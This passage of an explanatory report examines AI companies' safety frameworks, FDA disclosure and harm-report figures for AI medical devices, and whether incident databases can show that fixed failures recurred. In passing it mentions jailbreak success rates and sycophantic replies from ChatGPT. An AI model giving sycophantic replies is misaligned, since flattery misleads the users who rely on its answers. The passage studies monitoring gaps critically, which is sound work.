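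None of the companies set a clear numerical limit for their safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. If a company repaired a filter and the jailbreak success rate then rose from 0.5% to 3% over six months, its staff might well act, but readers of the company's framework couldn't tell whether it had promised to.

The frameworks also cover only catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The failures of ChatGPT and Grok described earlier mostly fall outside them, so even a framework with a perfect score wouldn't commit a company to counting sycophantic replies or sexualised pictures after a fix.

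Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written policies rather than their conduct. A company with careful engineers but a vague policy would therefore score badly, while one that broke detailed promises could score well. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a report on the model's evaluations, although its framework had committed it to sharing such results. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which is a reason for some caution about G42's rank.

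The scores are partly out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy version they cover with one built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. The new version also dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Regular risk reports could be a good place to publish whether repaired safeguards still work, if Anthropic repeats the same measurements in each one. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. They point out that, without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a lower standard.

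### What the disclosure figures measure

The most quoted figure on monitoring is that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release, as Dolin and colleagues put it. The figure comes from a 2024 review in *npj Digital Medicine* by Muralidharan and colleagues, who read the public approval summaries of 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Of the summaries, 62 (9.0%) contained a prospective study for surveillance after the device went on sale, which collects new data as doctors use the device.

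Manufacturers outside the 9% may still monitor their devices. A prospective study is more specific than a monitoring plan, so a manufacturer whose staff review complaints and test the software every month, but who don't run such a study, would not be among the 62. The summaries also describe what the FDA considered before the device went on sale, so they may leave out monitoring that started later. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, another review based on public FDA documents, warns that manufacturers may have given the FDA information that the agency never published.

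The figure is good evidence that the public can rarely find out from these documents how a manufacturer will monitor its device. It doesn't prove that the other 9% do monitor their devices, because a company can describe a study in its application and then recruit too few patients, or finish the study and never repeat it after an update. Someone would have to inspect manufacturers' records to learn how many actually monitor their devices.

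Reports of harm are just as hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared by July 2023. Harmful events had been reported for 5.2% of them, and manufacturers had recalled 5.8%. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may have been safer, but doctors may also be less likely to notice or report a software error than a broken implant.

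Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* makes a strong case that many failures go unreported. Hardian, which advises companies on medical software, searched the FDA's public records for stand-alone AI products. It found no harm reports or recalls in ten product categories, which together cover 244 authorised devices and include software that looks for cancers and fractures. Even accurate software of this kind will sometimes miss a tumour, so it would be surprising if none of these devices had ever contributed to a serious error.

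Three categories of stand-alone products accounted for 379 of the 388 reports. Hardian attributes many of these to a few manufacturers that reported problems themselves. The maker of RayStation, which plans radiotherapy, had reported small issues more than 90 times. HeartFlow, whose software models blood flow in the heart, regularly reviews its own results and reports possible missed diagnoses. These companies look worse in the database partly because they searched for failures, so a hospital that chose the device with the fewest reports might get one that nobody was checking.

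Hardian sells regulatory advice and has an interest in the subject, but anyone can check its count in public databases. Its claim that manufacturers aren't taking reporting seriously is harder to establish. Some of the 244 devices may have few users, and a doctor who catches a fracture the software missed may consider the miss an ordinary limitation, not a malfunction. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* also questions how well the FDA's reporting system, which covers all medical devices, captures problems particular to AI.

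Broader surveys also find limited disclosure outside medicine. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they publish about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and the topics companies were least open about included how their models are used after release and what effects they have. The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 agents and found that most developers shared little about safety and evaluations. Neither index shows how much these companies monitor internally.

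### Can incident databases show that a failure came back?

An incident database could fill some of this gap if it linked each failure to its fix and to any later failures of the same kind. Existing databases aren't built to do this. The FDA's public records come closest, because they contain both reports of harm and recalls. A researcher can look for reports about a device that are dated after its recall. But a report may concern a unit that never received the correction, or a different fault in one that did, so the researcher has to read the descriptions and compare software versions.

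The AI Incident Database lets its editors record "variants", further cases involving the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm. A variant can show that a failure happened more than once, but the second case may have occurred before the fix, so a count of variants can't serve as a recurrence rate. The database can also separate a failure from the consequences of its fix, as it did with Google Photos.

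Editors could make these records more useful by adding the date of any announced fix, the software version involved, and a link to the latest test of the fix by someone outside the company. For Grok's image editing, the entry would include X's announcement of 14 January 2026 and the Reuters tests later that month. If nobody outside the company had tested a fix, the link field would stay blank, so researchers could search the database for fixes that still need checking.
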